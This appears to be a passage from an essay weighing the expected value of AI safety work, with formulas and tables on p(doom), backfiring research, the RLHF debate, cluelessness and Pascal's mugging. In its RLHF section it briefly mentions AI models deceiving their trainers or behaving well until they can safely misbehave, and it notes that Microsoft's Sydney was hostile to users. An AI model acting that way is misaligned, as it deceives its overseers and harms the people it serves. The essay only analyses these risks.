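Another input matters nearly as much but gets little attention in the paper. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the survival minimum, as if someone who consumes \$47,000 a year could live on a single dollar. That puts people at more than 99% of the highest possible utility already, so growth has almost nothing left to offer them. A minimum of \$1,000 a year seems closer to the truth. Here are the acceptable risks with both minimums, the second recalculated from the same formulas:

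| Aversion to risk ($\theta$) | Acceptable risk as published | With a survival minimum of \$1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

At 9%, the threshold lies within the range of the surveyed researchers' medians, so a planner could no longer reject the technology based on those medians alone. Growiec and Prettner stress that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. They also warn that the function uses one number both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much risk of extinction humanity should bear, although nobody knows how the two are related.

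They also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody can stop the AI. Here they set $\theta$ to 1, which they consider conservative. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. Because consumption grows by 30% a year, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would have been. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up 25% of consumption. With a $\theta$ above 1, the planner would give up almost everything.

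Growiec and Prettner compare these prices with estimates that about \$50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. They call the underinvestment colossal. But the prices are for removing the risk completely. A patient who would pay \$100,000 for a certain cure might still be right to refuse a treatment that hardly ever works. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner have no formula for how much a given sum reduces the risk, so their figures only set an upper limit on what the planner should pay.

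### Where the estimates agree

Taylor, Hazem, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner all conclude that more people or more money should go into safety, and all of them get there at levels of risk that many AI researchers would consider low. The reason is the same each time. The stake is so large that the work can be worth a great deal even if it removes only a small part of a small risk. How much it removes is an assumption in every case:

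| Estimate | What it assumes about the effect of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazem | Each doubling of effort removes 5% of the risk | A career is worth \$5.1 million a year in donations |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | From a 1% chance of a 1% cut to a 50% chance of a 5% cut | A researcher saves 830 to 5 million years of life |
| Jones | Half the risk is removable, and a year's GDP removes half of that | 15.8% of GDP a year, or nothing once ten years of costs count |
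| Growiec and Prettner | Payment removes the whole risk | Avoiding a 10% risk is worth 87.5% of consumption |

The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate results would be. The estimates agree mostly because each multiplies a very large number by an assumed effect. Better forecasts of p(doom) wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Jones and Hazem, who would still differ about eightyfold over what the first \$290 billion would achieve.

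It is more useful to calculate how small the effect could be before the decision changes. In Hazem's calculator, the career is as good as giving away \$40,000 a year if each doubling of the field's effort removes 0.04% of the risk, or 0.4% if only people now alive count. Many people would feel confident that the true effect is larger, as long as they can rule out that the extra work makes things worse. None of these estimates includes that possibility.

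## Can safety work have negative expected value?

If safety work raises the probability of doom, its expected value is negative, and larger stakes make the harm greater. Michael Dickens and Eliezer Yudkowsky both raised this possibility in comments on Hazem's estimate in April 2026. Dickens called it the biggest thing missing from the model, and believes that much past safety research did harm. Yudkowsky thinks a person's effect on AI will outweigh everything else they do in life, so the whole difficulty is making that effect good. He thinks it is unlikely to be neutral, because even worthless research does harm by using up attention.

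Another forum commenter claims that most people in the field think some respected safety projects are raising the risk, and that they disagree only about which ones.

### How safety work could raise the risk

An AI system that reliably does what customers want is easier to sell. Research that makes systems more reliable can therefore attract investment and bring dangerous AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Dickens is mainly concerned with this harm. He wishes researchers had done more theoretical work, which companies can't turn directly into products.

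Safety researchers can also give false reassurance. They have reasons to speak well of their field, their colleagues and the companies that might hire them, so officials may think the problem is closer to being solved than it is. Yudkowsky complains about people who exaggerate their own impact and encourage others to seize on any sign of progress. Even successful work could reassure people too much, if it prevents small accidents that would have frightened them into taking precautions.

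Dickens suspects, with less confidence, that research on today's models draws people away from more important long-term work. The basic formula subtracts what a researcher would have achieved elsewhere, but it leaves out what the other people a project attracts would have achieved. Suppose a project lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points but draws in two researchers who would each have lowered it by 0.008 points elsewhere. The project then raises the risk by 0.006 points overall.

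Safety work can spread dangerous ideas. A researcher who finds a way to make AI both safer and more capable has career reasons to publish it. Warnings about AI can also make people want to build it. The scientist Michael Nielsen has reportedly suggested that one of the biggest effects of the early warnings was helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if he is right, this wasn't necessarily harmful, since less cautious companies might otherwise have taken the lead.

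### The break-even point

Suppose the work has a probability $q$ of lowering the risk by $a$ percentage points, and otherwise raises it by $b$ points. The expected reduction is

$$qa-(1-q)b,\qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad q>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point, the expected reduction is 0.2 points, or 16 million of 8 billion lives. If the chance of helping is ten points lower, at 50%, the expected reduction is zero. Here are the results, in percentage points, for work that lowers the risk by one point when it helps:

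| Chance that the work helps | Harm 30% as large as the benefit | Harm equally large | Harm twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.22 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The value of the alternative hardly affects these thresholds when the possible effects are this large. In an earlier example, a hundred people could save 40,000 lives by donating instead. To beat that, a programme that might raise or lower the risk by one percentage point needs more than a 50.025% chance of helping.

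Learning whether the work helps or harms can therefore be worth more than doing the work. Someone who is 60% confident that it helps, and could find out for certain, would do it only if it did, which would raise the expected reduction from 0.2 points to 0.6. An investigation that gives the right answer 80% of the time would still double the expected reduction, to 0.4 points.

This supports Dickens's advice to Hazem that people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid doing the same. Hazem had suggested adding a 10% chance that more research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the calculator's result by only a fifth. Dickens thought the explanation mattered more than adjusting the inputs.

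### A model that allows for backfiring

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released a cost-effectiveness model in 2023 that includes possible harm. Mo Putera, another commenter on Hazem's estimate, quotes the model's default settings for a small project on AI misalignment. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. A bad effect raises the probability of extinction by 30% of the amount that a good effect would lower it.

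The project thus has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. With these settings, the possibility of harm reduces the expected benefit by only 13%. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%, and if it were more than 2.3 times as large, the project would have negative expected value. The favourable result therefore depends on the assumption that failures are much milder than successes.

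When a reader asked why the default settings made a far larger AI project more likely to fail than the small one, a member of the Rethink Priorities team agreed with the reader's reasoning and said that all the default assumptions should be taken lightly. The defaults are placeholders and provide no evidence about how often safety projects backfire.

The model is more informative about how hard such projects are to evaluate. It draws 150,000 sets of random inputs and averages the results. When it includes the distant future, the average for work on existential risk can be positive in one run and negative in the next, because a few rare outcomes account for most of the value. The average stabilizes only after billions of draws.

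Rethink Priorities also warns against treating the inputs as independent. Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to contain 10 billion people or a trillion. A project has an 80% chance of helping if the future is small and a 40% chance if it is large. It lowers the risk of losing that future by one percentage point if it helps and raises it by the same amount if it backfires. On average, the project has a 60% chance of helping and lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. But it saves an expected 60 million lives in the small future and loses an expected 2 billion in the large one, so its expected value is strongly negative. Nobody has shown that backfiring and population are related in this way, but the example shows that a project can lower the risk on average and still have negative expected value.

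### The dispute over RLHF

The most detailed argument about whether a particular kind of safety research did harm concerns RLHF, which trains AI systems on people's ratings. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected it to run into problems when people could no longer judge what a system had done, or when a system behaved well only until it could safely misbehave. But he thought researchers would struggle to study those problems, or persuade anyone else to, before trying the simple method. Several proposals that are more ambitious, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques as RLHF. And researchers who build working systems learn how to put later safety ideas into practice.

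Critics argue that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano thinks this harm was small, because other methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well at the time, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thinks that holding back useful methods gains less time than it seems to, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then catch up abruptly. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

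He adds a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days and put him among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten.

One commenter thought the effect was much larger. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and the commenter believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and the older GPT-3. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as \$10 billion of investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was easier to use, and that the public had not yet noticed how good such models were. He expected training on good example conversations would have produced much the same success.

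Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter put total annual investment in AI at \$200–500 billion, so an extra \$10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure as plausible and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen. If each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk (an invented figure), one week adds about 0.02 points and sixteen weeks add nearly 0.4. For RLHF to have positive expected value, its benefits would have to exceed that added risk.

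Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney that was hostile to some of its users. This provided some evidence, though a single badly trained chatbot can't settle the question. The commenter thought Microsoft had probably trained Sydney without RLHF, and took its failure as a sign that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Another participant replied that Sydney had more basic faults, such as repeating itself, that better examples would have fixed.

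If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did less good as well as less harm. If it brought the method forward by only a year, it also brought the research that builds on it forward by only a year. Both effects shrink, and the sign of the net effect stays the same unless one shrinks by a larger proportion. Christiano might say that the harm shrank more, since companies had commercial reasons to develop RLHF but weaker reasons to study where it fails.

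Christiano concedes that the benefits of RLHF research would be mostly illusory if training on human judgements can't lead to safe AI at all, but he doesn't think anyone has shown this. He thinks the arguments that models will learn to deceive their trainers make the danger plausible but don't justify 90% confidence in it. Whether RLHF research did more good than harm therefore depends partly on whether the world is contested or doomed for that kind of research. Christiano doesn't claim that every improvement to RLHF makes the world safer, and he wants researchers to explain which important failure their work would address.

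### When faster AI helps and when it hurts

Suppose a safety project brings advanced AI forward by one month. In an easy world, people get the benefits of AI a month sooner, and in a doomed world, everybody dies a month sooner. In a contested world, either could happen, and people have one month less to prepare.

To compare these effects, suppose that AI that goes well saves 2 million lives a month, and that losing a month of preparation raises the risk in a contested world from 50% to 50.1%. If doom comes a month sooner, 8 billion people lose a month each, which is as much life as 17 million people lose if each had forty years left. The table gives the expected gain or loss in millions of lives:

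| World | Benefits arrive sooner | Less time to prepare | Doom arrives sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Contested | +1 | −8 | −8 | −15 |
| Doomed | 0 | 0 | −17 | −17 |

The optimist from an earlier section, who gives 94% credence to an easy world, expects the faster arrival to save about a million lives. The moderate, who gives an easy world 25%, expects it to cause about 11 million deaths. They could agree on everything the project does and still disagree about whether this side effect is good or bad.

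Counting future generations changes the optimist's answer. If 90 billion people are at stake, as in Hazem's calculator, the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk means 90 million expected deaths in a contested world, and the optimist now expects a loss of about 3 million lives. Someone who gives weight to future generations therefore has reason to oppose faster AI even at a low p(doom), if the extra time would make people safer. Christiano's point about catching up abruptly is a reason to doubt that it always would.

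False reassurance might help in an easy world by preventing needless restrictions. It does the most damage in worlds where technical research can't succeed but a halt to AI development could, because apparent progress may persuade governments that a halt is unnecessary.

### Can anyone tell the sign of long-run effects?

A more radical objection is that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of any action well enough to tell whether they are good or bad overall. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. *Summary of "Cluelessness" by Hilary Greaves* outlines an influential 2016 essay that distinguishes a harmless form of the problem from a serious one.

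Simple cluelessness is the harmless form. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road may change when that person has a child, and therefore which child is born and everything that child later does. The result could be wonderful or terrible, but there is no more reason to expect one than the other. Greaves thinks we can reasonably treat such possibilities as cancelling out.

Complex cluelessness means having specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, with no obvious way to weigh them. RLHF is an example because it may have hastened dangerous AI and may also have helped researchers make AI safe, and there is no reason to think these effects cancel out.

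The usual reply is to estimate every effect as well as one can and add them up. Greaves thinks this may be right but might miss something deeper. Suppose the evidence shows only that the work has between a 40% and a 70% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, and that it otherwise raises the risk by one point. The expected reduction then lies between −0.2 and +0.4 points. Averaging the range gives a 55% chance, which favors doing the work, but someone who finds every way of weighting the range arbitrary has no single answer.

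In "Maximal Cluelessness", the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines maximality, a rule for choosing when we can only give a range of probabilities. It permits any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. If safety work is better than doing nothing on some of those probabilities and worse on others, the rule permits both doing the work and leaving it undone. Mogensen raises this problem for efforts to prevent human extinction in the near future as well as for ordinary charity. He concludes that no convincing theory of choice takes both the long term and our uncertainty seriously while supporting the usual priorities of people who try to do the most good.

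DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further, arguing that people are uncertain about the futures they can imagine and unaware of many others that matter. They can't give probabilities to possibilities they have never thought of. They also can't trust their intuition that a project is good overall to account for those possibilities, because people who try to do good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, and more may remain. DiGiovanni argues that nobody is entitled to assume the unknown effects cancel out, though he doesn't claim they are bad on balance. He thinks the same problem affects supposedly safe choices, such as doing more research or saving money until people know more.

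His 2026 restatement, *Cluelessness*, starts from the condition that, to be justified in preferring one action to another, one must in some sense expect that an ideal version of oneself, able to take every consequence into account, would judge the first action better. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that people can reach such a verdict indirectly. For example, a chess beginner who can't see all the consequences of two moves may still have good reason to think that a grandmaster would prefer one of them. This works for chess, where the beginner can learn from thousands of finished games, but people working on AI safety have no such record.

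Another critic objects that the condition assumes one disputed view of what it means to compare actions impartially. *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess* defends best guesses. One consideration in their favour is that people who suspend judgement still have to choose. Someone who declines to work on safety will do something else, which will also have unknown long-run effects. Cluelessness alone therefore gives a donor no reason to prefer a health charity to safety work.

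Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that complex cluelessness is manageable for people trying to do good in the near term, but that serious attempts to improve the distant future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. This counts against safety work whose value comes mainly from future generations. It counts less clearly against work that also does near-term good by keeping the 8 billion people now alive from dying in the next few decades. Someone who values the work for that reason still has to decide whether it raises or lowers the risk, but can look for evidence, such as how many weeks a method has sped up AI development. DiGiovanni could answer that a person who sets the distant future aside is no longer impartial. Many people would accept that more readily than the conclusion that they have no reason to prefer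 one action to another.

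## Does a higher risk raise or lower what is at stake?

The examples so far used a fixed stake of either 8 billion or 90 billion lives. But the value of surviving AI depends on what happens afterwards, and people who are pessimistic about AI may be pessimistic about that too.

Suppose humanity faces one other danger, such as an engineered pandemic, and the two risks are independent. It has to escape both:

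$$P(\text{survival})=(1-p_{\text{AI}})(1-p_{\text{other}})$$

Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.9 points if the risk from other dangers is 10%, but by only 0.1 points if that risk is 90%. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) uses estimates of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next hundred years. On those figures, the same reduction in AI risk would add 0.92 points, so the other dangers would barely lower its value.

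Pessimism about every risk weakens the case for reducing any one of them but strengthens the case for reducing several together. If two independent risks are each 90%, removing one raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while removing both raises it to 100%.

The risks may also have common causes. A world so badly governed that only extra safety work saved it from AI is probably bad at preventing pandemics too. If the other risk is 10% on average but 40% in the worlds that the extra work saves, removing one percentage point of AI risk raises the chance of survival by 0.6 points instead of 0.9.

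### The same risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad extends this reasoning to all later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$ and every century carries the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

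At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that some work removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The difference made is $fr$. Surviving this century secures its value, $v$, plus the expected value of everything after it, so the stake is $v+v(1-r)/r=v/r$. Multiplying the two gives

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

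In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but humanity has less to gain by surviving, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. Thorstad concludes that the work may be valuable, but that its value isn't astronomical.

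The value of the work is the same at every level of risk only if the work removes a fixed fraction of the risk. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%. If it multiplies the odds of survival by $1+k$, as on the logistic curve, a small improvement raises the probability of survival by about $kr(1-r)$, and multiplying by the stake, $v/r$, gives $k(1-r)v$. The work is then worth most to the optimist, whereas it was worth more to the moderate when both had the same stake. With $k$ at 8%, it is worth 0.072 centuries at a risk of 10%, 0.04 at 50% and 0.008 at 90%.

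Assuming that later centuries are better than this one doesn't help pessimists much. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, to its square or to its cube. Cubic growth might happen if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The results are in multiples of the present century's value:

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
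|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Growth raises the value of the work at every level of risk, but raises it far more for people who think the risk is low, because they expect humanity to survive into the most valuable centuries. Lasting reductions in risk also add little value for people who think the risk is high. With no growth and a 20% risk per century, work that cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths as much as one century.

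### The time of perils

The stake becomes enormous again if the risk is high now but falls sharply once humanity gets through the present dangers. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after an idea of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops to a much lower level, $r_l$, for good. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$fv\big[1-(1-r)^N\big]+f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}},\qquad V_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

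The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period, which is never more than one century. The second is the value of reaching safety, for which humanity must also survive the other $N-1$ dangerous centuries. With a 20% risk in each of them, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
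|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

The stake is therefore large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

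When safety is worth far more than the dangerous period, whether a higher risk makes the work more valuable depends on how many centuries are dangerous. Nearly all the value then comes from the formula's second term, which is largest when $r=1/N$. If only one century is dangerous, removing a given fraction of the risk is worth more the higher the risk is. With two dangerous centuries, the value peaks at a risk of 50% per century, and with ten it peaks at 10%.

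Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all inconclusive:

- **Wisdom:** Humanity may become wise enough to handle its technology. But nobody has explained in detail how this would cut the risk many times over. Countries that already contain 5% of the world's population would care about at most twenty times as many people if they united with all the others.
- **Wealth:** Richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they may spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner has built an economic model in which this eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.
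- **Space:** Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars.

### Would aligned AI make the future safe?

Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that AI might end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. In the comments on Harris's summary of the paper, one reader objected that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another defended the omission, saying it is unproven that an aligned AI would fix everything forever.

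*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the arrival of superintelligence is closer to a single trial than to a danger like nuclear war, which could break out in any year that the weapons exist. If humanity survives it, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, much of the risk may never return. A benign superintelligence with a permanent lead over its rivals might also suppress other dangers. The reply gives a 5–10% chance that this or something else will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the writer called the estimate a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low.

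Even a small credence of this kind changes the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 200 centuries if the risk later falls and a tenth of a century if it doesn't. The expected value is about ten centuries, which is about a hundred times the value in Thorstad's simple model.

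Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which would give humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this risk is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is 37%. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should put the chance at about 18%, but using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%. The value of the distant future therefore depends mostly on the lowest risk a person takes seriously.

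Bentham's Bulldog (2025), the blogger who called himself a "rosy optimist" about AI, makes a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone before humanity got there. Together these lower the value of preventing extinction only a hundredfold, which makes little difference if the future might contain 10<sup>52</sup> people, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates. One commenter replied that the case for safety work now requires people to accept both that AI is dangerous and that, if handled well, it could remove every other danger. Many people who accept the first claim, including funders, may doubt the second.

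Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily, rather than the AI itself escaping control. If he is right, solving alignment could leave humanity at higher risk than before. A single system that suppressed every rival might prevent this, but it would need so much power that the outcome would depend entirely on its purpose.

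### Whose lives count?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, an example Thorstad also uses. If only people now alive count, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for millions of years.

Bostrom's figure matters most to people who hold the total view. On that view, creating a person who has fifty happy years is as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists. On person-affecting views, creating happy people has little or no value in itself. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, asks what preventing extinction is worth if only present people count. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would have destroyed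 about 247 billion years of life.

Lewis assumes an extinction risk from all causes of 0.01% a year, and supposes that spending \$1 billion removes a hundredth of one year's risk. That saves 247,000 years of life in expectation, at about \$4,000 each. Because he isn't sure of these inputs, he gives them ranges, which put the cost per year of life between \$1,500 and \$26,000, with a mean of \$9,200. He concludes that the work is a good buy compared with extra health care in rich countries, but probably not the best one. A charity that spends \$4,000 to save someone with forty years left pays \$100 per year of life.

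A higher risk closes that gap. If the risk is 1% a year, roughly what Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade implies, and \$1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the mean cost falls to \$92. Competing risks hardly change this result, because the benefit to present people doesn't depend on humanity lasting for thousands of years. If other catastrophes have Thorstad's 20% chance per century, someone with 32.5 years left would lose only about 4% of those years to them on average. Distant dangers also matter less on this view, since many present people will have died before those dangers arrive.

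Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year US government programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than \$400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At \$7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth \$1.27 trillion, or \$646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

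The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but don't measure. Jones's model, which also counts only present people, is less favourable because it assumes that money achieves much less. But AI safety and governance account for at most \$10 billion of the programme. By Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic, that part is worth its cost to Americans now alive if it lowers the risk by about 0.002 percentage points.

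Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base policy on the value of future generations, because doing so might lead them to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers to abandon any technology with a tiny risk. Voters would vote that government out. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on future generations. This seems plausible if the cheapest measures remove most of the avoidable risk, but less so if preventing doom requires giving up AI's benefits for decades.

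### How good would survival be?

People who count future generations also have to ask how good the future would be. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks that humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that a surviving civilisation will on average achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average for surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk of catastrophe.

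If $S$ is the chance of survival and $F$ is the fraction of its potential that a surviving world achieves, the ratio between the two gains is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F}$$

The ratio is greater than one whenever $S$ is greater than $F$. With $F$ at 10%, someone whose p(doom) is 50% gets a ratio of 9. The pessimist, whose p(doom) is 96.5%, gets about a third, and so has more to gain from survival. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) acknowledge that preventing catastrophe would also matter more if survival were very likely to lead to a near-best future.

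The ratio compares completely solving each problem, which no one can do. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that good futures are hard to improve, and he claims only that work to improve them is in the same range of importance as preventing catastrophe. The two kinds of work also overlap. He suggests giving advanced AI good values and preventing a few people from using it to seize power, and many safety researchers already work on these problems.

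MacAskill also expects worlds that needed saving to be worth less than worlds that were safe all along, because worlds that needed saving are more likely to be badly coordinated. Suppose surviving worlds achieve 10% of their potential on average, but those that survive only because of extra safety work achieve 4%. The stake for that work is then less than half of what the 10% average suggests. The stake can depend on the risk in this way too, but this reduces the value of the work much less than a 20% risk in every later century would.

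### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures in which humanity survives might contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. MacAskill discusses this possibility only briefly, but says that preventing it might be the top priority for people with certain values. Shulman and Thornley note that some people who care about the long term already put preventing suffering ahead of ensuring that future generations exist.

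In the basic formula, such futures lower $G$, the value of a future without doom. Suppose 90% of surviving futures are worth 100 units each and 10% are worth −300. The average is 60, which is 40% lower than if every future were worth 100. If the bad futures are worth −900 each, the average is zero, and if they are any worse, preventing extinction does harm on balance. People who think no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering reach this conclusion much sooner.

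But the value of doom, $B$, needn't be zero. AI that took control might keep people alive in terrible conditions or create minds that suffer. If doom averages −200 and surviving futures average zero, survival is still better by 200 units. Someone mainly concerned with suffering should ask whether it is more likely under human control or under misaligned AI, and whether a given project changes that. They may see work that only prevents extinction as bad, but they would see work that keeps a cruel dictator from controlling AI as good.

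### Which conclusions need the future to count?

The earlier example compared a safety career with donations that save 400 lives. The table shows how far the career would have to lower the risk to save as many, if survival is better than doom. (The second and fourth rows assume 10 billion lives per century.)

| What counts | Lives at stake | Necessary fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8 billion | 1 in 20 million |
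| Everyone, with a 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | 1 in 125 million |
| Everyone, on Hazem's estimate | 90 billion | 1 in 225 million |
| Everyone, with a risk of 0.01% per century after this one | 100 trillion | 1 in 250 billion |
| Everyone, on Bostrom's estimate | 10<sup>52</sup> | 1 in 2.5 × 10<sup>49</sup> |

Someone who thinks a career would lower the risk by more than one in 20 million can prefer it to the donations on any row, without deciding whether future people count or whether Thorstad is right about later centuries. His argument reduces the stake to about 50 billion lives, still more than the number of people now alive. It refutes the claim that safety work is worth almost any sacrifice, but the work may still be worth doing. If the career would lower the risk by less than one in 20 million, the case for it depends on counting future generations and, in the last two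 rows, on multiplying huge stakes by tiny chances.

The moderate's advantage over the optimist and the pessimist doesn't depend on counting future people. The stake is about the same for all three if only present people matter, and it is also the same if they count future people and agree that the risk will be low once AI has safely arrived. The advantage disappears only if a person's p(doom) is also their estimate of the risk in every later century, which is a strange belief about an event that may happen only once.

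## Does the reasoning break down when one person's chance is tiny?

Multiplying a huge stake by a tiny chance can make almost anything look worth doing. In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to do an astronomical amount of good in return. He is almost certainly lying, but whatever chance you give him of telling the truth, he can promise enough good that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

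A theory that implies you should pay if the promise is big enough is fanatical. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, however tiny, and any finite value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ such that a chance $\varepsilon$ of getting $V$ is better than getting $v$ for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever $V$ is greater than $v/\varepsilon$.

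Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, rejects both the claim that working on AI safety is like giving in to a Pascal's mugging and the reply that it can't be, because p(doom) is high. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. The stranger says this isn't a mugging because the chance of hell is 50%, but giving him your wallet still has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome.

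That reply shouldn't persuade anyone. The offer is a mugging because paying has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, whatever the baseline risk of hell. Similarly, someone worried about being mugged into a safety career needs to know how likely they are to avert doom, rather than the overall probability of doom.

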